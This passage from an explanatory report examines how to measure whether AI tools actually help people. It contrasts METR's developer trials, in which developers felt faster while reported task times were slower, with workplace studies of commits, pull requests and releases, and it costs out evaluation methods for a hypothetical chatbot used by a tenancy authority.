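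The participants were responding to written scenarios, so they had no symptoms and nothing at stake. People who are ill may describe their condition more fully, or may panic and describe it worse. Expertise does not seem to remove the gap. The same paper describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to a language model did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 physicians compared with conventional resources, although the model again did well alone. Newer models may be better at drawing out information, but testing this would require a new trial with users.

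### Felt speed and measured speed

Software developers are easier to study than patients, because they complete many tasks and can record their hours. In early 2025, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 developers. On average they had worked for five years on the projects in the study. The trial had four steps:

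1. Each developer listed real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided, for each task, whether AI was allowed.
3. The developers did the work, recorded their screens, and reported the time spent on each task, including changes after review.
4. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their speed.

They completed 246 tasks. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut the time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

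The raw difference was larger, at 34%, but the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. The developers reported the time for each task themselves, so the trial compares their overall impression with their own task-by-task records rather than with independently measured times. Screen recordings offered a partial check on those records.

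Labelled recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting and reviewing. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. With AI they also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so an evaluator who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings. The developers in the trial knew their large, mature projects very well, and a beginner or someone starting a new project might have benefited. The trial is strong evidence that users can be wrong about whether a tool helps them, but much weaker evidence about how much AI helps programmers in general.

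### Later models and a failing experiment

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had been in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

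Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) do not trust these figures. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* reports that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI might have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from \$150 to \$50 an hour. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The team believes that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but treats its data as very weak evidence of how much.

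It is also some evidence of helpfulness if people find a tool so useful that they refuse to work without it. But the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them, so users' enthusiasm can't replace measuring whether a tool helps.

METR has since tried cheaper methods. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its own staff to estimate that AI made assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. It treated this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people choose tasks that suit the tool, and some of those tasks would not have been worth doing without it. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day. Measured by time, she saved about a day, but she would never have spent a day on the chart, so her real gain is the value of having it.

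In a later survey, METR therefore asked 349 technical workers about value as well as speed. The median worker reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. For two claims of at least a tenfold gain, the researchers could see the work and were confident that the claim was too high.

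### Code written, merged, released and used

Workplace studies cover far more people than trials do, but most count outputs instead of timing a fixed task. A common unit is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study by He and colleagues of 802 developers at a company with a "2x" mandate, found that merged pull requests roughly doubled. AI-written requests were larger than others but as likely to be merged.

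In the same period, a merge became weaker evidence that a colleague had approved the change. The share of requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the total number of requests also doubled, say from 100 to 200, the number with no human review rose from 11 to 64. The company kept up by letting more requests skip human reviewers, rather than by having them review faster. However, the study found that AI-written requests needed no more rounds of review, which counts against the idea that they were full of faults.

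In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed work further towards the user, comparing more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before and after they took up AI tools. *Commits*, or saved changes to code, rose by a cumulative 40% with tools that complete lines of code, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%. More new apps reached the main app stores, but downloads and reviews did not rise to match.

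Their explanation is that the slowest step limits the whole process. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one does little to replace the other. A simple formula with that elasticity shows the effect. If $A$ is AI effort, $H$ is human effort and both have equal weight, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

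If AI effort $A$ and human effort both start at 1, raising $A$ by 180% raises output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by no more than 26% unless people also did more. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a tool can help a lot with one step and have a much smaller effect on the result.

Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) found a similar result across 718 firms, where code review held back the gains from AI agents. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that pull requests in the study rose by 23%, but the average time from request to merge rose by 49%, and the number of completed features did not change significantly.

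| Study | What the researchers counted | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Developers' impression of time per task | 20% less |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 | Reported time per task, with AI allowed at random | 19% more |
| He and colleagues | Merged pull requests | About double |
| Demirer and colleagues | Commits, with autonomous agents | 180% more |
| Demirer and colleagues | Software releases | 30% more |
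| Demirer and colleagues | App downloads | No matching rise |
| Chen and Stratton | Completed features | No significant change |

These results are compatible because they concern different questions, tools and people. Only Becker and colleagues assigned AI at random. In the other studies, developers or firms that adopted AI may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of help. An app that ten people depend on adds almost nothing to the total, and the market may have had little room for more apps of any quality.

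### What each measure costs

METR's first trial shows how much it can cost to measure an outcome. The researchers labelled 143 hours of recordings, or 29% of the developers' working time, which implies a total of about 490 hours. At \$150 an hour, the developers' pay came to roughly \$74,000, not counting staff time. For the survey, METR paid about 70% of the respondents an average of \$200 each, or about \$49,000 in total, but the survey reached 349 people, compared with 16 in the trial.

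For the authority, the sample size drives the cost. Suppose half of tenants recover their deposits without the chatbot, and the authority wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. It needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{0.1^2} \approx 385$$

tenants in each group, or 770 in all. If recruiting and phoning each one costs \$50, the trial costs \$38,500 and takes months. A rubric for 300 questions would take 150 hours of advisers' time if each question needed half an hour, which is \$6,000 at \$40 an hour. For 1,000 preference ratings at three minutes each, the authority would pay tenants for 50 hours, or \$1,000 at \$20 an hour. These prices are invented, but a real project could fill in its own.

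| Decision | Suitable measure | Authority's cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an update broken the reply format? | Checkable instructions | A few days to write, then minutes per run | Correct format, wrong advice |
| Which faults should the developer fix? | Expert rubric | \$6,000 and several weeks | Points for minor virtues hide a serious omission |
| Which of two accurate chatbots do tenants find easier to use? | Preference rating | \$1,000 and about a week | Confident or long replies win |
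| Should the authority pay for a chatbot at all? | Outcome trial | \$38,500 and several months | The product changes before the results arrive |

The authority can use the cheaper measures to decide which product to trial. It might reject products that fail the format checks, have advisers score the rest, and run the trial only on the highest-scoring one. It should also keep each participant's conversation and score it with the rubric. If tenants who received high-scoring letters recover their deposits no more often than others with similar cases, the advisers have been rewarding the wrong things and need to rewrite the rubric before using it to choose the next version.
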